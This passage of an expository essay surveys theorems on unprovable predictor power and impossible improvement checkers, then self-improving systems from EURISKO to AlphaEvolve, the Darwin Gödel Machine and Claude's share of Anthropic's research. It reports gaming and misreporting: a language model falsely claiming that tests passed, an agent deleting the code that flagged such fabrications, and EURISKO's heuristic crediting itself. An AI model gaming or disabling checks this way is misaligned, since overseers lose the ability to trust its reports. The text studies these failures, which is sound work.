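Once k is large enough, only the endless programs can print that many digits, so the predictor chooses from exactly those programs. With more data, it also rules out every program that prints a different sequence. Writing down h takes about n bits, which is most of the predictor's length.

There is no general method for calculating h, because that would mean working out which programs run for ever. But h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, so anyone can list 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidate programs, one for each possible value of h, and prove that at least one has power n, though it is difficult to prove which.

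### Why no proof can identify one

Suppose a formal system F, a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them, proves only true statements. A program S goes through all the proofs in F, one after another. If S finds a proof that some program has power n, it prints that program and stops.

1. S contains the axioms of F, some code for searching, and the number n. The axioms and code take a fixed number of bits, a, and n takes about log₂ n bits.
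2. So if S ever prints a program p, the complexity of p is at most about a + log₂ n.
3. But F proves only true statements, so p really does have power n, and its complexity is more than n − c.
4. When n is large enough, n − c is greater than a + log₂ n, so p cannot exist.

For any such n, then, F does not prove that any specific program has power n. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of F this begins when n is on the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

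A mathematician could switch to stronger axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that any statement unprovable in one system is provable in another, if only because someone can add it as an axiom. But by Legg's argument, axioms that prove a program has a power of one million must contain nearly a million bits, and the mathematician would need some reason to believe them. Human designers have no advantage over machines here, because the theorem is about what follows from a set of axioms, whoever writes the proof.

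### How much this matters in practice

The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are very slow to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, apart from a few early digits. After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. From the programs that match the digits so far, it picks the first in a fixed order and predicts that program's next digit. Any sequence too slow for this predictor is too slow for anyone to use. At a billion billion steps per second, a computer would need about 40,000 years to run the 2¹⁰⁰ steps allowed for the hundredth digit.

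Legg has proved that a particular short program can learn every sequence that people could feasibly compute. This is already a very general ability, and it softens the unprovability result a good deal. Nobody can prove that a program has power n, which includes learning sequences that are slow to compute, but no practical machine has that power anyway. A practical machine has to answer within some time limit, such as 2ᵏ steps after k digits. A short program can print a sequence in which each digit differs from what one of the predictors within that limit predicts, coming back to each predictor infinitely often. None of them ever learns this sequence, although its complexity is low.

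However, the short predictor is useless as a design. After 100 digits it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, and it might make a huge number of mistakes before it settled on the right one. A practical learner has to do well with limited data and time. Legg notes that his bound on complexity has a counterpart that takes running time into account, since reversing a guess takes almost no time. But he doesn't settle whether anyone could prove that a particular design learns quickly from realistic data, which he expects to be much harder to analyse.

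Legg concludes that at some point the development of very general predictors must become "mainly an experimental endeavour". Elsewhere he writes that mathematics cannot be used to discover extremely powerful ones, but his theorem shows only that nobody can prove they have found one. Someone could still write down the right program by luck, since one of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidates is correct. Testing the program would not prove it correct either, because after any number of correct guesses the next could still be wrong. But experiments can provide evidence, and engineers had little more than that when they made neural networks work.

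### No automatic checker gets every case right

A self-improving system might not need to know how powerful its successor is, only whether each proposed change is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no fully automatic checker can always judge this correctly either.

The checker is a program that reads the current system and a proposed replacement, and always finishes by accepting or rejecting the replacement. Ideally it would accept every real improvement and reject everything else, but no checker can do both. Either is easy alone, since a checker can accept every improvement by accepting all replacements, or avoid every bad change by rejecting all of them.

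The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current system prints 0, so its score is 0. Someone then proposes to replace it with a program q, which works like this:

1. q runs the checker on the proposal to replace the current system with q.
2. If the checker accepts, q prints 0.
3. If the checker rejects, q prints 1.

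To do this, q must refer to its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. If the checker accepts q, q scores 0 and is no better than the current system. If the checker rejects q, q scores 1 and would have been an improvement. The checker always finishes, so it must make one of these mistakes. The same argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

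Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can decide a non-trivial question about what other programs do. They go further by ruling out some natural ways around it:

- The checker could have an easier job. Instead of judging every proposal, it could pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains any. This is also impossible in general, even if the checker can read the code that generates the list, because that code can put a program like q on it.
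- The checker could toss coins and be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. But an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin tosses and go with the likelier answer. It would then always be right, which is impossible.
- The makers could keep the checker secret. This makes q harder to write, but there is still a proposal that the checker would get wrong.

These are worst cases, and few real proposals will be as perverse as q. A more realistic danger is that an AI system sees which of its changes the checker accepts, learns to predict the checker, and then produces changes that pass without being better.

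If its axioms are true, a checker that requires a proof, like the one in a Gödel machine, accepts only real improvements but misses infinitely many of them. A program can list all the provable improvements by searching through proofs, but no program can list all the real ones, because it would have to recognise every system that scores 0, including those that run for ever without printing anything. If the proofs missed only finitely many real improvements, a program could add those to its list and make it complete, which is impossible.

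### Tests with a time limit

The impossibility no longer holds if the checker tests a limited number of proposals and runs each for a limited time. It can then try them all, so it will find a proposal that scores better than the current system within those limits if one exists. The program q no longer causes a problem, because it has to run the whole checker, which takes longer than the time allowed for testing q. It therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

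But the checker is now right only about the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls. Here is their construction with ten tasks:

| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
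| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The original system solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to pass the test on any of them. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another. The checker detects the gain but not the loss, because the system was already failing the test on the task it can no longer do. No program in this series refers to itself or is designed to fool the checker.

Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They don't know how badly this could fail if the system adapts to the schedule of longer tests. The example is contrived and provides no evidence about how often real tests mislead people this way, but it shows that a system can pass a sound test at every step and still end up worse than it started.

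These theorems apply only to programs, so they do not cover a checker that consults a person. But if the person always gives an answer, and some program could in principle reproduce those answers, the person would also get some proposal wrong.

### Finding a machine without knowing that it is right

Gödel believed that no machine could match the human mind at mathematics, but he did not think he had proved it. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) gives his argument for a more cautious conclusion. Suppose that a machine M can prove exactly the mathematical statements that people could prove if they had unlimited time and memory. Suppose also that people know M's program and can prove that all its theorems are true.

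1. People can then prove that M is consistent, because true statements never contradict each other.
2. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, M cannot prove this.
3. So people can prove something that M cannot, and M does not match them after all.

If a machine like M exists, either people don't know exactly what its program is, or they cannot prove that it works correctly. Gödel made this point to the logician Hao Wang. He also said that people could never prove such a machine equal to their own mathematical intuition, but that they might discover one empirically. For example, they might come to trust a machine after watching it solve every problem they gave it.

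The human mind might itself be a machine of this kind. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that it would then be "unable to completely understand its own functioning". The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems show that minds are not machines. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that they show only that if he is a machine, he might be unable to find out which one. Even if someone showed him his own program, he could not prove both that it was adequate for arithmetic and that he could prove everything it could.

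*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) explains how logicians have since made this exact. They study an idealised knower that knows basic arithmetic and every logical consequence of what it knows. It also knows that everything it knows is true. William Reinhardt proved that such a knower cannot know which program it is, though Timothy Carlson proved that it can, without contradiction, know that it is some program. Similarly, people can prove that one of the candidates on Legg's list has power n, but not which one.

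Unlike Benacerraf, AI systems may be able to read their own program. Horsten's *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (2005) reports that in 1972 Gödel asked whether it would be paradoxical for a machine to know its own program completely. Alexander's *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) shows that it need not be, by constructing an idealised machine that knows exactly which program it is. Everything this machine knows is true, but unlike Reinhardt's knower, it does not know that this is so. A machine of this kind can know its exact program or know that everything it knows is true, but not both.

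Alexander also considers groups of machines that know each other's programs. The machines can be ranked so that each knows that all those below it are always right, provided that the ranking does not descend for ever. An endless series of successors in which each machine knows that the next is always right would break this condition, because every successor would have to rank below its maker. Alexander finds that no such series is possible if the machines also know some basic facts about infinite orderings. Fallenstein's sequence of theories can go on for ever because it requires trust only in statements of a limited form.

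The self-understanding claim does not require a learner to know that it is always right. A learner could propose a theory of why it generalises, use the theory to predict the effect of a change to its training, and test the prediction by making the change. Physicists and engineers accepted Carnot's theory of heat engines on this kind of evidence, without being able to prove that they themselves were always right.

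## Programs that search for learning algorithms and for their own parts

Engineers can test whether a change improves a learner even when nobody can prove that it will. Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that propose changes to a learning algorithm, or to their own code, and keep the ones that score well. How far each program supports the claims about self-improvement depends on what people supplied, what the program found, how the results were checked, and whether they were built back into the system that found them.

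Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from around 1980, was an early program that could rewrite its own methods. Lenat gave it heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. EURISKO used these to propose new designs and new heuristics, and it then used the new heuristics in the same way. In 1981 it designed a fleet of spaceships that won a national war-game tournament. A simulation of the battles tested its ideas, and Lenat regularly reviewed the results and threw out bad ones. He credited himself with about 60% of the win. One new heuristic earned a nearly perfect rating by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable idea, so Lenat had to move part of the code to where heuristics couldn't change it. Progress then stalled. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that this kind of search had worked because the early rules were short pieces of code, in which a small change often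 produced another meaningful rule. They said most changes to longer rules produced nonsense. Lenat decided that such programs needed far more everyday knowledge, and he spent much of the rest of his career supplying it by hand.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, dropped the requirement that the program improve itself. They wanted to know whether artificial evolution could find a complete learning algorithm using little more than school mathematics. Each candidate was a short program in three parts:

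- Setup runs once and gives the variables their starting values.
- Predict reads an example and writes down a prediction.
- Learn sees the correct answer and changes the variables.

Every program in the starting population was empty. The search then repeated this cycle:

1. Pick about ten programs at random and copy the most accurate one.
2. Usually make a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction, deleting one, or changing which variable an instruction reads.
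3. Add the copy to the population and delete the oldest program.

Each processor core could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second, and the largest experiment ran 10,000 of these searches in parallel.

In one experiment, candidate programs had to learn from examples to reproduce the outputs of "teacher" networks, which are small neural networks with random weights. With only one teacher, evolution found a program that had the teacher's weights written into it. With a hundred teachers this no longer worked, because each teacher had different weights. Evolution then produced a two-layer neural network that learned its weights by gradient descent, including the correct formula for passing the error back from the second layer to the first. This method, called backpropagation, had taken people decades to develop.

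Real and colleagues made this result easier to reach by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the length of each part to match that solution. The search was still hard. Even for the much easier task of fitting a straight-line relationship, with similar restrictions, only about one in ten million random programs was acceptable.

Their main experiment gave away less. The full list had 65 operations, which they chose because students typically learn them by the end of high school, and it left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. The parts could be any length. The tasks were to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs, such as cats and trucks. In 13 of 20 runs, the result beat a standard two-layer network. On the final test, with full-sized versions of the photographs, the accuracy was:

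- 84.06% for the best evolved algorithm
- 82.22% for the two-layer network
- 77.65% for a simpler method without a hidden layer

The evolved algorithm used several techniques that researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the inputs and combining the weights from different stages of training.

People still supplied a lot. The list of operations included max(0, x), the standard unit of a modern neural network, and a step function that gives its slope. The three-part template also assumed that learning means making a prediction, seeing the answer and adjusting. But it ruled out some important methods, because the program saw only one example at a time and had no loops. Real and colleagues accept that their search space still contained implicit bias.

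The search produced algorithms, but people had to work out what they did. Real and colleagues removed redundant instructions, looked for snippets that had evolved several times independently, and deleted them to see whether accuracy fell. This sometimes led to a sensible explanation. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when it did not. But nobody knew why 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate using the average of the weights when there were ten kinds of object instead of two.

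None of the evolved algorithms ran the search that found them. Real and colleagues started some later searches from the evolved neural network, but the procedure for changing and selecting programs stayed the same.

### A learning rule that beat the hand-made ones

AutoML-Zero mostly rediscovered old ideas. Five years later, a machine found a reinforcement learning rule that outperformed the best ones people had designed. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game. The learning rule must determine how each reward should change the agent's behaviour, which is difficult because a reward may depend on a move the agent made much earlier.

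Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a paper in *Nature*, made the rule itself a neural network. It reads what an agent did, what the agent predicted and what reward followed, and then produces targets for the agent to move towards. Training happens on two levels:

1. Many agents play different games, and each agent learns using the current rule.
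2. An outer training procedure changes the rule in whatever direction would have made the agents earn more reward.

The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. Under hand-made rules, an agent usually predicts something specific, such as its total future reward. Here the outer training could determine how the predictions are used.

The resulting rule surpassed all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. A blog's *Paper Notes* (2026) on the work gives its score as 13.86, on a scale where random play usually scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a few very high scores cannot account for it. But the rule had been developed on these same games. Its good results on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack are more telling, because it was not developed on those games. A second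 version, developed on a more varied set of 103 games and other environments, performed better still.

In this case people supplied the games, the general form of the rule and the outer training procedure. The game score was the checker. The rule improved the agents, whose experience then improved the rule, but the outer procedure never changed.

The rule is also harder to read than an evolved program because it consists of a network's weights, so Oh and colleagues had to study how it behaved. They found that the agents' predictions reflected large rewards that were coming soon and how varied the agents' future choices would be. This shows what some of the predictions are about, but it is not a theory of why the rule beats the others.

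### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

Unlike these two systems, AlphaEvolve made something that helped to build a later version of itself. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the program had improved the training of the language models it runs on. This is the closest case so far to a learner discovering part of the theory of its own construction.

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks which parts it may change, and supplies another program, the evaluator, that scores the results. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that then runs without human help:

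1. Choose a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with some others for inspiration.
2. Show these to a language model with their scores, and ask for a better version.
3. Apply the changes that the model suggests to the parent.
4. Run the new program through the evaluator.
5. Store the program and its scores in the database, and repeat.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs, since one that scores badly now may contain an idea that becomes useful later. The basic loop resembles AutoML-Zero's, but a language model trained on a great deal of code proposes much better changes than random mutation does. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of attempts, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used smaller models, needed millions. In 2025, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was slower but produced better suggestions.

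One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results concerns matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in running a neural network. The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, or grids of numbers, takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7, by multiplying sums of entries, such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂), and then adding and subtracting the results. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

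AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built in 2022, treated the search for better schemes as a game. Each move added one product to the scheme, and the aim was to finish in as few moves as possible. It found a scheme for 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the scheme works only in an arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, the best known scheme that could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices still needed 49.

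AlphaEvolve found a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 products. It had no special machinery for matrices, and it found the scheme indirectly, by improving a program that searches for schemes. Such a scheme is a list of 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 coefficients, which set how much of each matrix entry goes into each product and how much of each product goes into each entry of the answer. Novikov and colleagues started with an ordinary program that adjusts these coefficients by gradient descent until the scheme gives nearly the right answer. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty for coefficients that were not whole numbers or halves, and a different way of taking each step. The evaluator rounded the coefficients and checked that the scheme was exact.

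AlphaEvolve improved a procedure much like those used to train neural networks, and that procedure found the new scheme. AlphaEvolve improved the best known results for 14 matrix sizes in all. For 3 × 3 matrices it matched the record of 23 multiplications, and nobody knows whether that is the minimum.

Going from 49 to 48 multiplications is a small gain, but it compounds when the scheme is applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of 4 × 4 blocks use about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90. The new scheme also uses complex numbers, which take more computation than real numbers. It matters mainly because people had been trying to beat 49 for 56 years.

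### A faster way to train its own models

The new schemes did not speed up Gemini's training. That gain came from a much more ordinary piece of engineering.

A kernel is a small program that performs one type of calculation on a chip. To multiply large matrices, a kernel cuts them into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The checker only had to measure running time, because changing the tile size does not change what the kernel calculates.

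The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so the original kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. AlphaEvolve also reduced the work of improving the kernel from several months of engineering to a few days of automated experiments.

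Gemini proposed the rule, and Google used it to train Gemini faster. But the change did not make the resulting model any better at proposing changes. Google could use the saved time to train a model for longer, which might help a little, though Novikov and colleagues do not measure this. They describe the gains as moderate and say that each round of this feedback loop takes months.

AlphaEvolve's search for matrix multiplication schemes went less well when it used only a small language model, which shows that a better model would help. The search also went less well when it had no database and always started from the same program. So the links needed for recursive self-improvement exist, but one of them is very weak.

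AlphaEvolve also found a new formula for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of the company's AI chips, although other design software found the same saving independently.

People still specify what counts as an improvement, and this can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) is a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They spent many months discovering constraints they had forgotten to state and adjusting the scoring until the program produced valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same division of labour in a project on encryption software, where people wrote the instructions, the first program and the evaluator.

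Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to design learning algorithms directly. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve found new methods for games with hidden information, such as poker. One of them, VAD-CFR, adjusts the weight it gives past regrets according to how unstable they have been. It outperformed the best existing methods that the researchers compared it with. But AlphaEvolve does not learn by playing such games, so there was no obvious way to use VAD-CFR to improve AlphaEvolve.

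### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) feeds every successful change back into the system. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it rewrites itself, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. It began as a simple coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and some code that let the model run commands and edit files. The agent could rewrite that code, but the model stayed the same.

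The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. It then works as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. Examine the records of the parent's attempts at programming tasks, and suggest a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
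4. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were sensible but not very surprising. The original agent had to replace a whole file to change one line, while its descendants could edit single lines. They could also make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

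An agent that is better at programming should also be better at improving its own code, since that is a programming task. To find out whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the system with one feature missing. The Polyglot figures here are for a smaller set of tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
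| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always change the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always change the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points gained came without self-improvement, because the original agent was good enough to design much better agents. The other 11 apparently came from letting improved agents make the later changes. Improved agents also broke fewer of the new agents they produced. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the changes. This is good evidence that one improvement can help find the next, at least for a while. The size of the benefit is uncertain because scores vary between runs. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the controls would need similar repeats.

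The archive mattered even more. Without it, one bad change could spoil everything that followed, and the system made almost no progress. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents.

Some of the improvements also helped other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised each Claude model's score on that test by little more than one point. Its evolved code may have been making up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models did not have.

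### Gaming the check

Zhang and colleagues also tried to stop the language model from falsely reporting that it had used a tool. It sometimes wrote, for example, that it had run tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. They made the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever the model actually used a tool. If the model copied these markers into its own text, the checker detected the fabrication.

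One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the fault. Another got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes by deleting the code that wrote the markers. The model still invented results, but the checker could no longer detect them. The instructions prohibited changing the markers, and the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. This kind of cheating happened more often when they did not hide it.

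No automatic checker can judge every change correctly. The proof of that theorem uses a very contrived program, but here an ordinary edit was enough to fool the checker. Lenat had the same problem with EURISKO. His remedy, preventing the program from modifying some of its code, would have stopped this trick, but it would not stop an agent from finding a weakness in the test itself.

### Letting the search change too

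The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept these rules fixed to save computing power. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks, and they expected that letting the system change the rules too would take far more computing power.

Later systems have started to change the search. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. People designed that rule. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, however, can both edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

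In *FreeEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. Their system follows written instructions on how to test new agents, which ones to keep and when to stop. An outer process rewrites these instructions and scores each version by the quality of the agents it produces. The system improved agents by an average of 13.6 points on tasks it had not used for development. When the researchers used the rewritten instructions to improve a fresh agent, it scored 6.9 points higher than with the original instructions. The system had therefore learned something about how to search, in addition to accumulating good agents. People still chose the tests used to measure improvement.

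### Changing the training itself

All these agents leave the weights of their language model unchanged, although the weights contain most of what the model can do. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) instead automated post-training, the further training that a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. The system trained NVIDIA's Nemotron, which has 30 billion weights, with the goal of doing well in a public competition on logic puzzles.

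People wrote a complete, working training program that scored 0.80. In each of four rounds, eight AI agents each started from a fresh copy of it. One agent ran it unchanged to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data. Another agent then read all the results and wrote instructions for the next round. The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked 8th out of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

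The agents used two checkers, an internal test and the competition's public leaderboard. At first the two scores rose together. In the third round the internal score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93, largely because the agents had learned how to train the model on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score only rose from 0.84 to 0.85. The agents also tried giving equation puzzles less weight, which lowered the internal score for those puzzles without lowering the leaderboard score. For the fourth round, the system stopped aiming for higher internal scores and looked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score even if the internal score fell. The internal score then dropped to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

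Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system detected that its own measure had become misleading. That seems partly right, since the agents did work out which measure had gone wrong and where. But people had already written rules that made the leaderboard the final authority and flagged the gap between the two scores as worth watching. The final gain of 0.01 is small enough to be luck, and the researchers ran the whole process only once. The system also used the leaderboard to choose its changes, so its score there may be somewhat inflated, though the same could be true of the human entries.

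The agents' findings from each round went into the instructions for the next, but the trained model did not go back into the system in the same way. Shi and colleagues started every round from the same program, rather than from an earlier winner, so that they could compare results fairly. They had first tried a team of specialist agents that built on each other's unfinished work, but accidental differences accumulated until nobody could tell which changes had helped.

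*EvoTrainer* (2026) also lets the system revise the diagnostic tools it uses to interpret its training runs. A small model trained with its recipe scored 4.39 points higher on software tasks than with a recipe by human engineers. Neither system has invented a fundamentally new type of learner. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that in its experiments the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

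### What went back, and what nobody explained

| System | People supplied | The program found | Checker | Did the find go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics and a battle simulator | Fleet designs and new heuristics | Simulated battles and Lenat | Yes, until progress stalled |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 operations, a three-part template and the tasks | Small networks trained by gradient descent | Accuracy on new images | Only as a starting point for later searches |
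| Discovered reinforcement learning rule | Games, the form of the rule and the outer training | A rule better than hand-made ones | Game scores | It trained the agents, but the outer training never changed |
| AlphaEvolve, matrix schemes | A simple search program and an evaluator | A scheme with 48 multiplications | An exact check | No |
| AlphaEvolve, kernel | The existing kernel and real matrix shapes | A better rule for choosing tiles | Running time | Yes, it cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
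| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model, a simple agent, tests and selection rules | Better tools and ways of working | Programming tests | Yes, into the agent's code but not its language model |
| A-Evolve-Training | A working training program and rules for the search | A better post-training recipe | An internal test and a leaderboard | Lessons did, but the trained model did not |

In every row, people chose the checker. The clearest successes are in areas such as running time and exact arithmetic, where results are easy to check and hard to dispute. The field as a whole shows the same pattern. Tan and colleagues sorted 22 subjects into five levels by how hard their results are to check. Of the 55 working self-improvement loops they found, 53 were in the three easiest levels, where a program can run a test, simulate the outcome or try to reproduce a published result. *Recursive Self-Improvement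 in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly found that systems improve most where the checker is most reliable.

The systems that used their discoveries to improve themselves also changed only some of their parts. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the code around a fixed language model. AlphaEvolve helped train its language model faster but did not redesign it. No model in these experiments trained a successor that was measurably better at designing the next one.

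These systems support the improvement claim, since programs have found better learning rules and better ways to train models than experts had. They offer much less support for the self-understanding claim, because all the checkers rewarded performance and none gave credit for an explanation. AlphaEvolve's language model often gives a reason for a change, for example that a larger network will capture more complex patterns, but the evaluator tests only whether the change works, so a change that raises the score survives even if the reason for it is wrong.

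A-Evolve-Training came closest to producing an explanation. Its agents had evidence that the equation puzzles were not limiting the model's leaderboard score, because the score hardly changed whether the model got better or worse at them. This is a small causal theory, and it predicted which changes would be a waste of effort. But it covers only one model in one competition, and does not come close to explaining why neural networks generalise.

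## Language models that do AI research and mathematics

Each program that searches for learning algorithms does one part of an engineer's job, with a goal and a checker that people chose in advance. By 2026, AI companies were giving language models much more of the job, including diagnosing failed training runs and designing experiments. How much of the work of building language models do the models now do themselves, and does any of that work amount to theory?

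### What Claude does at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was a few per cent before February 2025. The 80% figure counts only lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. In October, Infobae reported that Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that Claude's share of code contributions in September was above 90%.

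A line of code might change the learning rule or add a button to a web page, and the engineer who asked for it may have specified exactly what it should do. So the figure shows who writes most of the code, but it is weak evidence of who designs it.

Anthropic also runs a test that is closer to research. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

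Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result is no reason to expect a full-sized model to train 52 times as fast. The comparison with a human is more informative because both start from the same code, although a person with several weeks might get well past a fourfold speed-up. Like AlphaEvolve's kernel optimization, this task has a clear goal and a reliable checker.

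In another project, Anthropic left more of the decisions to the model. A group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? The measure was how much of a gap the method closed:

(score of the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that closed half the gap would score 70. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

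Anthropic tested Claude's judgement about what to try next in research. It found 129 moments in records of real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and showed Claude only the work up to each one. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. It preferred the model's step in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

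Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the 64% doesn't show that the models have better judgement than a researcher. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than the 64%.

The broadest estimate came in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy):

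- At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.
- At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without any person involved.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that more than 90% of the work was at a level where Claude either collaborated or led, and that none was at AL5. The company's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. That is a reasonable way to cover a whole company, but a record of who did a task may not show whose idea it was.

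### Does the help make progress faster?

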